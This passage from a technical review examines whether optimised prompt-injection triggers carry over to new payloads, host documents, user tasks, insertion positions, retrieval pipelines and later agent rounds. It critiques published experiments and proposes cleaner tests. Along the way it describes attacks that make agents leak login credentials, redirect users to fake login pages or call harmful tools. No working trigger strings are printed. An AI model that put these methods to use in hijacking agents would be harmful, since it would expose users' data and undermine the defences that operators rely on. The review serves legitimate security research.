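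The trigger now has two parts, t₁ and t₂, and the payload between them is the target output yᵢ, the exact text that the model should produce. The trigger works roughly like an order to ignore everything else and repeat this text. The payloads vary widely, but the model has to do the same simple thing with all of them.

Liang and colleagues built 5,000 training cases, 1,600 validation cases and 800 test cases from two public instruction datasets. Each payload was a wrong answer to the user's request, an irrelevant answer in the right format, or a normal answer taken from another conversation. Half the cases used JSON, a format that lets other software read the model's output. In one example, the user wants a list of animals sorted into carnivores and herbivores, and the payload is a neatly formatted answer that lists the elephant as a carnivore.

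The outputs matched the payload exactly in 67.8 per cent of test cases on Qwen-2 (7B) and 54.1 per cent on Llama-3.1 (8B). With a handwritten sentence that had the same purpose, the exact match rate was about 12 per cent on each model. The next table separates the two formats and adds a more lenient score, which also counts replies that continue after the payload or differ from it very slightly.

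| Model and format | Handwritten, exact match | Learned, exact match | Learned, lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, JSON | 23.4% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen-2, plain text | 0.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1, JSON | 23.1% | 54.8% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1, plain text | 0.8% | 53.4% | 82.2% |

This is evidence that a learned trigger can work with payloads it was not trained on, and that its advantage over a handwritten trigger can be large. The apparent effect of a payload's format also depends heavily on the scoring. On Llama-3.1, the two formats are about equally hard if the match must be exact, but plain text is far easier under the lenient score. In some cases the model copied the payload correctly but then kept copying, through the second half of the trigger and into the rest of the document. In another, it corrected the capitalization of an old song title, which even the lenient score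 counted as a failure. Such near misses were rare. Most replies were either almost identical to the payload or had hardly anything in common with it.

The rates are lower than those in *Neural Exec*, but reproducing a text exactly is a stricter requirement than satisfying an LLM judge, so the difference doesn't show which method generalises better. Liang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods. They used only the handwritten sentence as a baseline and wrote that no existing research had the same aim, although *Neural Exec* had appeared earlier that year.

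Liang and colleagues also don't separate unseen payloads from unseen contexts, since every test case combines a new payload with a new context. In two of the three ways of creating payloads, the payload is an answer written for that particular context and would be odd in another. The third uses borrowed answers, which have no such connection. Separate results for these would have shown whether the trigger works when the payload is unrelated to the user's request, but Liang and colleagues don't report any. The comparison of formats has a similar weakness, since a JSON payload always appears in a context that asks for JSON.

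Liang and colleagues found almost no relationship between success and the injection's share of the total input, which they take as a sign of robustness across different outputs. That seems too generous. The share depends on the length of the surrounding prompt as well as the length of the payload. As they point out, a long payload might also distract the model more but be harder to copy, so the two effects could cancel out.

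They don't report success on the training cases either, and the omission matters more here than in *Neural Exec*, because with a test result of 54 per cent, success on the training cases could be up to 46 points higher.

A trigger that makes the model copy text could be very useful to an attacker who knows exactly what the model should output, such as a database command. But an attacker who wants an assistant to reveal the user's address can't supply the address for it to copy, because they don't know it. They need the model to carry out an instruction, and a trigger's success at copying is weak evidence that the model would do so.

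### Leaving out a whole kind of instruction

Neither Pasquini and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues held out a whole category of payload. Some work from 2026 comes closer. Hofer and colleagues held out a travel suite with new attacker goals, but everything else in it was new as well. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to produce injections. It reports how many of 949 *AgentDojo* pairs of user task and attacker goal a given suffix succeeded on. That total doesn't show whether the suffix works for one goal with every user task or for many goals with a few tasks each.

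*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) separates training and test data more deliberately, but to test a program that detects injections. The experiment builds injections from five pools of parts, one of them payloads. The detector is trained on injections made from 70 per cent of each pool and tested on injections made from the other 30 per cent. It caught 88 per cent of the test injections when they were embedded in ordinary text, with a false alarm rate of 4.7 per cent. Because all five parts were new at once, the result doesn't show how many of the misses were due to the payloads. The held-out payloads may also be of the same kinds as those used in training.

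A direct test would leave one category of instruction, such as requests for code, out of the search for a trigger and then try the finished trigger on that category. Requests for code may simply be harder payloads, so the researchers would also need a trigger from an otherwise identical search that included them. If the trigger trained without requests for code succeeded on 70 per cent of them and the one trained with them succeeded on 90 per cent, the 20-point difference would measure the effect of unfamiliarity. One full search can serve as the comparison for every category, so a study of five categories would need six searches, or 24 if it used four random seeds for each.

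Instructions with short answers would be easier to test. Pasquini and colleagues removed them before the search, but they come from the same collection as the instructions that were used. Researchers could run the existing triggers on a few hundred of them and on a matching sample of instructions with longer answers, using the same prompts and positions. Comparing the results would show whether the triggers depend on the length of the answer.

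## Does a trigger work in documents and user tasks it was not trained on?

An attacker chooses the payload but rarely controls everything around it. The owner of a web page can write the whole host document, but needs a trigger that works whatever visitors ask about the page. Someone who leaves comments on a hundred sites also needs the trigger to work in a hundred different documents. Testing new documents and new user tasks separately would be useful for both cases, but many experiments change the two together.

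### Five training samples and seven user tasks

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested triggers across seven user tasks, some meant to produce a fixed reply and others with one of two looser aims. They attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, so the exact rates are now mostly of historical interest. They set 15 attacker goals and searched for a separate 150-token string for each. They asked ChatGPT for sample replies with danger ratings from 1 to 10, then adapted the goals from some of those rated 5 or higher. One goal is to send the user to a fake login page, and another is to advise the user to turn off their antivirus program.

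The goals fall into three groups of five:

- With a static aim, the model gives the same fixed reply whatever the user asked.
- With a semi-dynamic aim, the model begins with fixed content and then answers the user's request.
- With a dynamic aim, the whole reply concerns the user's request but includes the attacker's content, such as a claim that the model can't summarise the document until the user sends more private information.

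For the last two aims, the target reply quotes the user's instruction, so part of the reply varies by task, but each string still serves only one aim.

The search was a version of GCG with momentum, in which each round also uses the gradients from the previous round. Momentum raised success from 79 to 81 per cent for the static aim and from 21 to 37 per cent for the semi-dynamic aim.

Liu and colleagues used only five training samples. They then added each string to the end of 200 test texts for each user task. The table gives their success rates, which they scored by exact match for the static aim and by keyword for the others.

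| User task | In the training data? | Static | Semi-dynamic | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect duplicate sentences | Yes | 84% | 14% | 70% |
| Correct grammar | Yes | 92% | 52% | 30% |
| Detect hateful content | Yes | 96% | 16% | 14% |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Yes | 72% | 10% | 64% |
| Judge sentiment | Yes | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Detect spam | No | 92% | 50% | 10% |
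| Summarise | No | 36% | 68% | 32% |
| Average | | 81% | 37% | 39% |

The first five rows mainly test new documents, since the user tasks were familiar but nearly all the texts were new. Static success in these rows averages 88 per cent. Liu and colleagues don't report success on the training samples, but the drop from training to these rows can't have been more than about 12 points. Most of the texts are very short, such as text messages and single sentences, so the 150-token string was usually much longer than the text it was added to. The result is therefore weak evidence that the string would work at the end of a ten-page report.

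Spam detection and summarisation test whether a trigger works on user tasks it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues write that their method "maintains its performance" on unseen instructions. With the static aim, this is true of spam detection but not of summarisation, where the success rate was 36 per cent, compared with an average of 88 per cent on the other six tasks. The unfamiliar task may explain this drop.

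The semi-dynamic results make it doubtful that novelty alone caused the static drop. Summarisation was just as unfamiliar there, yet it had the highest success rate of the seven tasks, at 68 per cent, while the other six averaged 32 per cent. The success rate for spam detection also varies with the aim, from 92 per cent for static replies to 10 per cent for dynamic ones.

Some user tasks seem better suited than others to a given attack aim, whether or not the tasks were in the training data. A request for a summary may lead the model to write several sentences. That would make it harder to get a short fixed reply with nothing after it, but easier to get a false notice followed by an answer. This explanation is a guess, and Liu and colleagues leave the question to later research.

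Success was higher on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones by 24 points for the static aim and 25 for the dynamic aim, but 31 points lower for the semi-dynamic aim. Averaged over all three, it was 54 per cent on familiar tasks and 48 per cent on unfamiliar ones. I would not read much into that six-point difference, because the unfamiliar results come from only two tasks and the semi-dynamic rates for familiar tasks range from 10 to 52 per cent. As with new kinds of payload, measuring the effect of novelty would require a second search that included summarisation.

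### Why the handwritten injections scored zero

The handwritten injections that failed on every task included a "combined" attack, which joins several tricks and had done well in an earlier benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute its failure to the attacker's goals. In earlier studies, the attacker often tried to replace one harmless language task with another, whereas these goals would mislead or harm the user.

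A handwritten injection contains a harmful request in plain words, so Llama-2-7b-chat's refusal training can stop it. The automated search looks for any string that makes the target reply more probable. To succeed, the string must overcome both the model's refusal and the user's task, so it is partly a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues' handwritten attacks with a harmless payload succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time on other undefended models.

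The zeros are therefore evidence that the learned strings were better at producing harmful replies. They are almost no help in judging whether handwritten triggers carry over from one user task to another, because triggers that failed on every task had no success to carry over.

Liu and colleagues also added defences to the application's prompt. One put quotation marks around the document, another warned the model about instructions inside it, and a third reminded the model of the user's task. Liu and colleagues report that these three consistently failed to stop the static strings, even though the search had not included them. Two other defences altered the string itself by rephrasing the text or breaking its tokens into smaller pieces. Across all five defences, the static strings' success fell by 32 per cent. It recovered to 85 per cent of its original level when the search included the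 defences.

### New instructions on one page, and one instruction on new pages

Johnson and colleagues varied the user task and the document in separate experiments on a web agent. The agent reads a web page through its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's links, buttons and other elements. Its prompt contains this outline, the user's instruction and a list of actions it can take. Johnson and colleagues placed the trigger at a point in the page where an attacker could write.

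In the first experiment, the page stayed the same and the instruction changed. The five pages belonged to a chess site, a binary-numbers game, a tour company, Norway's mission to the United Nations and Google Translate. The lowest success rate on new instructions, 83 per cent, was on the tour company's page, where the string was meant to make the agent click a banner advertisement.

The agent was more likely to give the correct response instead of the target one when the user's instruction had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. In other failures, the agent began by reasoning about the user's goal, as its prompt suggested. Johnson and colleagues think both kinds of failure happened because some other way of starting the response was already very probable. If they are right, success on new tasks depends partly on how specific those tasks are, and a test set full of vague instructions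 would overstate the success rate.

The second experiment kept the instruction fixed and varied the page, using login pages from forums and social media sites. On each page, the string was inside a pop-up that represented a malicious browser extension, so the text immediately around it probably changed much less than the rest of the page.

The agent leaked both username and password on seven of eight training pages but only three of eleven new ones, a gap of 60 points. With so few pages, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 15 to 81 points, so the trigger was probably less effective on new pages, but the drop could be modest or very large. The agent leaked at least one of the two credentials on six of the eleven new pages, so the trigger still had some effect on pages where it did not fully succeed.

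The strings seemed to work better on new tasks than on new documents, but this may be because the two searches differed. The first used 25 training contexts and the second only eight, and the second string had a harder aim. Johnson and colleagues also did not test whether one string works with new instructions on new sites, as a general attack on web agents would require.

### The same question about new texts, then a different question

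*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) makes a closer comparison, though not with a chat model. Liu and Xiao also worked on the 2024 experiment. The target is Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text by giving a probability for each permitted answer. The developer's question corresponds to the user task, and the text to the host document. The attacker adds a short suffix to the text to turn a correct and confident "yes" into "no". As with a fixed-output string, the target answer is always the same.

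They used nine datasets for this comparison, ranging from news items to court decisions, each with its own question, such as whether a text is about a company. For each dataset, they searched for one suffix on ten documents and tested it on 30 new ones (24 for one dataset). They excluded words related to the subject of the dataset's question from each suffix, because such words might change the correct answer.

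The suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers (43 per cent) when the documents were new but the question was the same. The rate ranged from 10 to 67 per cent across datasets, and a neutral note of similar form changed no answers. Liu, Wang and Xiao then tried each suffix on the other eight datasets, which had different kinds of documents and questions, and the average rate fell to 18 per cent.

One suffix accounts for much of that 18 per cent. Liu, Wang and Xiao optimised it on full-length scientific papers, and it changed 90 to 100 per cent of the answers in five other datasets. The other eight suffixes must therefore have averaged at most about 13 per cent outside their own datasets.

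The exceptional suffix changed only half of the answers on new papers from its own dataset. On news items and paper abstracts, it did far better than the suffixes optimised for those datasets, which changed only 10 per cent of answers. So familiarity with the documents and question was not the most important factor in these cases. Liu, Wang and Xiao searched for one universal suffix per dataset, and some searches may have found better suffixes than others. Training on long documents might also have helped, but one suffix is not enough to establish that.

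Handwritten injections again did badly, changing no correct answers in 10,240 paired tests on emails. Most simply asked for a different label and contained nothing harmful, so this failure needs a different explanation from the one for Llama-2. Jev receives the developer's question and the untrusted text in separate fields, which may help it treat commands in the text as content.

### How many training contexts does a search need?

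With only a few training contexts, a search can choose a string that happens to suit them but works poorly elsewhere. Suppose that a string works in a share *q* of all contexts, and that the *n* training contexts are independent. The probability that it works in all of them is

qⁿ

A string that works in half of all contexts has about a 3 per cent chance of working in every training context if there are five, 0.1 per cent if there are ten and one in 34 million if there are 25.

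Those odds matter because a search tries many strings. Liu and colleagues' search in 2024 compared 256 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds, or 256,000 in total. If every candidate worked in exactly half of all contexts, about 8,000 would still succeed in all five training contexts by luck. With ten training contexts, about 250 would succeed in all of them, and with 25, almost certainly none would. These numbers are only a rough guide because real candidates are often near-copies of one another.

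The calculation also shows why variety matters. A string that works with one request to summarise a news story will probably work with requests to summarise similar stories, so ten such requests are not ten independent contexts.

Even so, training on ten varied contexts can be enough for a trigger to work in new ones. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) searched for strings against StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions inside documents. The payload told the model to print one word, and the learned string followed it at the end of the document. Each of the ten training samples had its own user instruction and text. The search could use saved versions of the model from different stages of the defence training, which an attacker would not normally have.

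Yang and colleagues tested each string on 198 other samples from the same collection, AlpacaFarm, and on 500 from a separate one, SEP.

| Model and defence | Training samples | Same collection | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 100% | 75% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, SecAlign | 100% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 100% | 89% | 96% |
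| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, StruQ | 100% | 88% | 92% |

The gap between the training samples and new samples from the same collection ranges from 1 to 25 points. Only one of the six strings did much worse on the separate collection, SEP, and three did slightly better there. SEP has its own injected instructions, so the payload may have changed as well as the document and user task, which makes the one large drop harder to explain.

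The training rate of 100 per cent is weak evidence of how well the trigger works in general, because the search optimised the trigger on those same ten samples. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true rate as low as 72 per cent. Such a small training set is an unreliable baseline. For example, an ordinary GCG search against Mistral with StruQ produced a string that worked on three of the ten training samples but on 58 per cent of the new ones.

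Longer strings also generalised less well when Yang and colleagues tested lengths of 20, 25 and 30 tokens against Llama-3-8B with SecAlign. All three strings worked on every training sample, but success on new samples fell from 75 per cent at 20 tokens to 64 per cent at 25 and 46 per cent at 30. Overfitting is a reasonable explanation, because a longer string has more room to fit peculiarities of the training samples. But with only one result per length, some of the decline could be due to luck. Length alone can't determine how well a string generalises, because the 150-token strings from 2024 carried over well to new texts after training on only five samples.

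### One context, many contexts, or more varied ones

Training an injection trigger on a single context seems not to be enough for it to work in others. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024), which studies suffixes that force a fixed reply, reports that a suffix fitted to one prompt is not universal. The *FlipJev* results leave open whether training on several documents helps an attacker who cares about just one. Suffixes optimised on ten documents changed 43 per cent of answers on new documents, while separate searches for individual documents succeeded 32 per cent of the time. But a search over ten documents could make up to 50,000 queries, against 2,000 for a single document, so the difference may not be due to the number of documents.

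The evidence from jailbreak research is more mixed. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) compares one search over ten harmful instructions with ten separate searches over one instruction each. With a changed objective, the separate searches consistently produced at least two suffixes that each worked on more instructions than the suffix from the joint search. A string can therefore be made more general without fitting it to more contexts.

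*TROPT* (2026), a software framework for such searches, also compares training on one instruction with training on ten. Many of its attacks place the learned string inside a handwritten jailbreak template. The template alone, with a row of exclamation marks in place of the learned string, achieved 72 per cent universality. Optimising the string on one instruction added at most about six percentage points. With ten instructions, two of the template-based methods did worse than the template alone. The template left little room for improvement, so this is weak evidence that extra instructions don't help.

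These results may not apply to prompt injection, where the string also has to override an unknown user task. The range of training contexts may therefore matter more for injections.

The variety of training contexts is harder to study than their number because adding contexts usually adds variety too. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) comes close to separating the two, again with requests that a model would normally refuse. One search used 22 prompts, each from a different category, and another used 20 prompts from only four categories. The suffixes generally did better on their training prompts than on new ones, but they had some success in unseen categories. The two searches used different test prompts, so their scores don't directly show whether variety helped.

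Comparing injection studies with one another doesn't reveal a clear effect of number either.

| Experiment | Contexts in the search | What was new in the test | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, static aim | 5 samples | Documents, with familiar user tasks | 88% |
| Johnson and colleagues, login pages | 8 pages | Documents | 27% |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama with SecAlign | 10 samples | Documents and user tasks | 75% |
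| Liu, Wang and Xiao, same question | 10 documents | Documents | 43% |
| Johnson and colleagues, single pages | 25 instructions | User tasks | 83% or more |
| Liang and colleagues | 5,000 cases | Payloads, documents and user tasks | 54–68% |

Liang and colleagues used a thousand times as many cases as Liu and colleagues and had a lower success rate, but their trigger had to make the model copy a different text each time. The models and scoring rules also differ between rows. A fair test would keep the model, aim and test set fixed and run searches with, say, 1, 5, 25 and 125 training contexts, using several random seeds for each. It should also give every search the same total compute, since otherwise those with more contexts would have an extra advantage.

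## Does a trigger work wherever it is placed?

Many of the tests described so far used a single insertion point. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues (2024), Chen and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues put the injection at the end of the text, so their results can't show how it would have performed elsewhere. An attacker often has to use whatever position is available, such as a comment box halfway down a page.

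"Position" can mean four things. Suppose that the owner of the soup recipe page has hidden an injection in it.

- Within the page, the injection could come before the ingredients, in the middle of a step or after the last line.
- The assistant might read five recipes at once, and the soup page could be the first of them or the last.
- The application might cut the page into chunks and pass on only a few, in which case the injection may never reach the model.
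- An agent planning a dinner party might open the page in the second round of its work or in the twentieth. In each round, the agent reads everything it has collected and chooses its next action.

### Beginning, middle and end

Pasquini and colleagues wanted a trigger that works anywhere in a document, so their search picked a new random position for every prompt in a batch. A token replacement that helped only at the end of a document would usually score worse than one that helped in most positions.

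They also barred line breaks from the trigger. Many handwritten triggers contain blank lines, which make them awkward to hide in the middle of a sentence, but a one-line trigger can go there.

The host documents were mostly single paragraphs and short pieces of code, so the search covered a much narrower range of positions than a 50-page report has. The test also used random positions, but Pasquini and colleagues don't report success by position. The success rate could therefore be as low as 55 per cent in one fifth of each document and still produce their average of 91 per cent.

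*LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long documents, compares injections placed in the introduction, methodology or conclusion for a paper-review task, and in the first line, the middle or the last line for code review. Injections in the middle or at the end consistently succeeded more often than those at the front. In code review, the success rate rose from 53 per cent at the front to 87 per cent at the end.

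The pattern is different in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies documents that poison an agent's memory. The test application used "spotlighting", a defence that marks outside text to help the model recognise it as data. The researchers tried five insertion points and two kinds of attack, labelled "LLM behavior" and "agent action". The table gives the injection rates.

| Insertion point | Kimi-K2.6, behavior | Kimi-K2.6, action | GPT-5.5, behavior | GPT-5.5, action |
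|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 6% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| A quarter of the way in | 61% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Middle | 58% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 53% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| After the document | 3% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

On Kimi-K2.6, the attack did almost as badly at the end of the document as at the beginning. The researchers had adapted the attack to the defence, and such an attack may need marked text on both sides, though this is a guess. The two results together make it unsafe to assume that the end of a document always favours the attacker. The small differences on GPT-5.5 are hard to interpret because the attack rarely worked on that model.

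Both comparisons show how well a given attack works in different positions, but not whether a learned trigger has adapted to the position where it was optimised. As with new kinds of payload, testing this would require two triggers from otherwise identical searches, one optimised at the end of documents and the other at the beginning. Both would then be tested at the beginning.

*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) includes a similar test for programs that detect injections. The researchers trained detectors on passages with the injection only at the beginning, only in the middle or only at the end. Each detector did well at the position it was trained on and significantly worse at the others, though those trained on middle positions carried over best. A detector is a different kind of program from an attack search, but the result shows that training at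 one position can produce something that works less well at other positions.

### How moving a string can change its tokens

A search program builds a trigger from tokens, but an attacker can only plant it as characters. The application splits those characters into tokens again when it prepares the model's input, and the split depends partly on the neighbouring text.

Suppose a learned trigger begins with the token "ship". If the attacker inserts it directly after "friend", the application's tokeniser may produce a single token for "friendship". The text still contains every character of the trigger, but the model doesn't receive the trigger's first token. Even a space can change the token, since many tokenisers use one token for "ship" at the start of a line and another for "ship" after a space.

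These tokenisation changes mostly affect tokens near the edges of the string, but a trigger with a prefix and a suffix has four edges. Each part touches the host document on one side and the payload on the other. Moving the injection changes the text next to the outer edges, and changing the payload changes the text next to the inner ones. If the tokens at both ends of a five-token suffix changed, 40 per cent of the suffix would be different. Some triggers could therefore fail with new payloads because their own tokens have changed.

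Hofer and colleagues guarded against part of this problem in their *AgentDojo* study with a round-trip check, which converts a candidate's tokens into text and back, and rejects the candidate if the tokens have changed. The check excludes strings that could never reach a model in their intended form. But a string that passes by itself may still split into different tokens beside new text, so a thorough test would repeat the check on the whole input for every placement. Researchers could then compare trials in which the trigger kept its tokens with trials in which it didn't.

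### Which part of the input?

A model's input can contain several documents, and the attacker may control only one. Pasquini and colleagues included such inputs in their search for triggers, with up to five documents outside the attacker's control. In their printed examples, the attacker's document is sometimes first and sometimes second. They don't report whether the order affected the attack's success.

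*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of attacks on models that write compliance documents, compares injections inside the source document with injections appended to the prompt. Injections succeeded in 57.0 per cent of trials inside the document and 73.2 per cent at the end of the prompt. For attacks that tried to override the model's instructions, the rates were 37 and 58 per cent. The appended text came later in the input and was also outside the document, where a model may be more likely to treat text as instructions. Either difference could explain the gap. An attacker who can only edit the document can't place text at the end of the prompt.

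On a web page, the section containing an injection may matter more than its distance from the top. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested injections in different sections of a site called NetworkIn. With Llama 4 Maverick, nearly all successful attacks came from the "About" section, which contains ordinary prose about a person. The effect of the insertion point also depends partly on the user's task. When the user sent the agent to a particular section instead of only stating a goal, success rose from 52 to 59 per cent in "About" and stayed about the same or fell elsewhere.

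*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) isolates location more carefully by keeping the payload fixed and changing only where it appears. Location affected attack success in all three of the paper's agent environments, and choosing both location and wording made attacks more successful than choosing wording alone.

### Does the injection reach the model at all?

A RAG application splits documents into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk, and later the user's query, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The application gives the language model only the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the query. An injection can therefore fail if the splitting cuts it in two, or if the application doesn't select the chunk that contains it.

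The risk of a cut depends mainly on the chunk size. If the cuts fell at random, the probability that one of them would go through an injection would be roughly

L / C

where L is the length of the injection and C is the length of a chunk, with L smaller than C. An injection of 150 characters would have a 30 per cent chance of being cut with 500-character chunks and a 15 per cent chance with 1,000-character chunks. Real programs prefer to cut at natural breaks, especially line breaks. This is another reason why Pasquini and colleagues barred line breaks from their triggers.

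They measured survival in a simulated RAG application. For each run, they took a question from SQuAD 2.0 as the user's query and its paragraph as the host document. They inserted the injection at a random point, mixed the paragraph with others from the same dataset, and ran the cutting and selection steps. A run counted as a success only if the selected text contained the entire injection. They repeated this 500 times for each trigger and setting, varying the chunk size and the number of chunks selected.

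With 500-character chunks, which the paper describes as the usual default, the learned triggers survived about 80 per cent of the time. The handwritten triggers did worse, mainly because their line breaks made them more likely to be split. Smaller chunks lowered the survival rate for every trigger because they were more likely to split the injection and left less room for the relevant text around it.

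The test was easy in some respects. The host paragraph was the one that belonged to the user's question, so it was about as relevant as a document could be. It also competed with few other chunks for selection. The paper uses the same letter, k, for the number of other paragraphs and the number of chunks selected. If these were equal, and each paragraph produced two chunks, then with k = 5 the application would have selected five of 12 chunks. Pasquini and colleagues also used the same embedding model here as in the search, where it helped favour triggers that barely changed the apparent meaning of the host document, so survival with another embedding model could be lower.

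Survival means that the injection reached the model. It doesn't mean that the model obeyed it. The success rate of 91 per cent comes from a separate test, which assumed that the injection had already reached the model. If the two outcomes were independent, the chance of both would be

0.80 × 0.91 ≈ 0.73

An attacker would then succeed about 73 per cent of the time, which is lower than either rate alone. Assuming that the two outcomes are independent makes little difference with rates this high. If both rates applied to the same attacks, the combined rate would be between 71 and 80 per cent, however the outcomes were related. The larger problem is that the rates come from different tests, so the 73 per cent is only an illustration. The retrieval test used only questions and answers, while the other test also included summaries, translations and code.

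### Retrieval from a large collection

The survival rate can be far lower when the injection is one of many documents that could be retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues used 11 standard collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They took 100 queries from each collection, added one malicious text for each query and checked whether it was among the top five results. Text that they had not optimised for retrieval was never in the top five, so its survival rate was zero, however likely the model would have been to follow the injection.

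They then placed a short learned prefix before the injection. They call it a "trigger fragment", but it only serves to get the text retrieved, so it is not a trigger in the *Neural Exec* sense. With a prefix of five to ten tokens, the malicious text ranked in the top five almost every time on seven of the collections. Collection size had no clear effect. Success depended more on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the query, because the malicious text had to outrank that document to reach the top five.

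These results can't be compared directly with the 80 per cent in *Neural Exec*. Chang and colleagues optimised each prefix for one known query, an advantage that a universal trigger lacks. Pasquini and colleagues, however, placed their injections in a paragraph that already matched the query. The unoptimised texts in the later study had no such paragraph around them, and might have done better inside a relevant document.

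Chang and colleagues also ran the whole process, from the query to the model's answer. The injection was a handwritten instruction to answer "Yes" to everything, and the models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. They describe success as often close to 100 per cent, but the values in their heat map average about 65 per cent. Models did not always obey the injection when it was retrieved. Retrieval was nearly perfect for both the DBPedia and FEVER collections, but the whole attack succeeded on average about 93 per cent of the time on DBPedia and 48 per cent on FEVER.

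Another of their experiments comes close to the missing test of unfamiliar positions. They optimised prefixes for the start of a text and then moved them further in. With most of the eight embedding models, the text still reached the top five more than half the time. With OpenAI's embedding model, the rate fell from 80 per cent at the start to almost zero at position 20. A prefix optimised for the end of the text achieved 60 per cent on the same model, so a prefix can work later in the text. Most of the drop probably came from moving the prefix away from the position it was optimised for. The experiment tested only retrieval, but language models also process tokens in order, and their response to a learned trigger could depend on position in a similar way.

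### From the second round to the twentieth

An agent's input grows as it works, because each action and its result are added to the history. *SEAL* tests whether an attack still works when the agent encounters it late in a task. The researchers began with a handwritten attack. They described a harmful tool as a translation utility and included instructions in the description to use it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. In a 20-round task, they planted that text once, in the tool output just before the round they were testing, and recorded whether the agent called the harmful tool in that round.

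The test covered every round from 2 to 20, with 20 runs for each, or 380 runs per model. Qwen-2.5-7B did not call the harmful tool, even in the early rounds. Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes called it early on, but the attack's success rate soon fell to almost zero.

The corrupted text was always in the latest tool output. The tool's description came earlier in the input, and the history between the two grew with each round. The decline may be due to this growing distance or to the total input length. Adding irrelevant text to an early round would help show whether length alone could cause the decline.

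A further experiment shows that the agent could still act on the description late in the task. When the researchers began the agent's reasoning with a few words that mentioned the corrupted text, Qwen-2.5-7B called the harmful tool about 90 per cent of the time even in its worst round. Neutral opening words had no consistent effect. The model could evidently connect the corrupted text with the tool, but it rarely mentioned that text in its reasoning unless the researchers supplied the opening words.

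*SEAL* defines an attack as ε-persistent if

P(aₜ = T | Cₜ) ≥ ε for every round t in which the cue appears

Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t, T is the harmful tool, and Cₜ is everything in the agent's input at that point. The cue is whatever is supposed to make the agent call the tool, such as the corrupted text. The worst round determines ε because the inequality has to hold in every round. This worst-case bound is closer to the literal meaning of "universal" than an average is.

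However, the main experiments report an average. They use seven tasks of six to ten rounds, with one run for each possible position of the cue. In one version of the attack, the learned trigger is the corrupted text itself and moves from round to round. In the other, the trigger stays in the tool's description and only the cue moves. The first version is therefore the better test of position, and the table compares it with the handwritten attack by the number of positions at which each worked.

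| Task | Positions | Handwritten, Qwen-2.5-7B | Learned, Qwen-2.5-7B | Handwritten, Llama-3.1-8B | Learned, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, first task | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Wikipedia, second task | 7 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Calls for papers | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Film recommendations | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Google Maps | 9 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Reddit | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
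| All tasks | 52 | 4 | 39 | 38 | 47 |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the learned triggers worked at 75 per cent of positions and the handwritten attack at only 8 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the handwritten attack worked at 73 per cent, so handwritten attacks do not always fail in later rounds. The learned triggers did not become steadily less effective in later rounds, but only three tasks lasted beyond round 8, and none beyond round 10. The researchers did not report results for learned triggers on the 20-round task in which the handwritten attack had failed badly.

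A separate test covered five tasks, with slight randomness in the agent's choices and 20 runs per position. Each task's success rate in its worst round was between 65 and 80 per cent. Some of these minimums may be low by chance, because each is the lowest of several small samples. If the true rate were 80 per cent in each of nine rounds, there would be about a 56 per cent chance that at least one would show 65 per cent or less.

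The worst-round test also favours the attack by leaving out the Google Maps task, where the trigger had worked at only three of nine positions on the same model. Its Reddit result favours the attack too, but is hard to reconcile with the main experiment. Without randomness, the attack failed at three of nine positions in the Reddit task, yet with a little randomness it succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time at every position. Slight randomness would not normally turn consistent failures into frequent successes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

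### One trigger for all rounds, or one for each?

The aggregated triggers in *SEAL* combine strings that the search first fitted to single contexts, each being one practice task at one round. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the context-specific triggers failed at every position in the first Wikipedia task, the Google Maps task and the Reddit task. The aggregated triggers worked at all six positions in the Wikipedia task, three of nine in the Google Maps task and six of nine in the Reddit task. On Llama-3.1-8B, context-specific triggers already worked at nearly every position in four tasks, so aggregation could add little there.

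Some of the gain on Qwen-2.5-7B may come from selection, because the aggregation step starts with the context-specific trigger that has the best average score and then searches for improvements. Comparing the final trigger with that starting trigger would show how much the merging contributed.

The researchers also adapted an earlier attack, UDora, to produce a fresh trigger for every round. This requires an attacker who can watch the agent and run a new search while it works. The fresh triggers succeeded at five of six positions in the first Wikipedia task and eight of nine in the calls-for-papers task. A single aggregated trigger succeeded at six of six and eight of nine. The methods differ in other ways too, but in these two tasks at least, the fixed trigger was not obviously less effective for having to work in every round.

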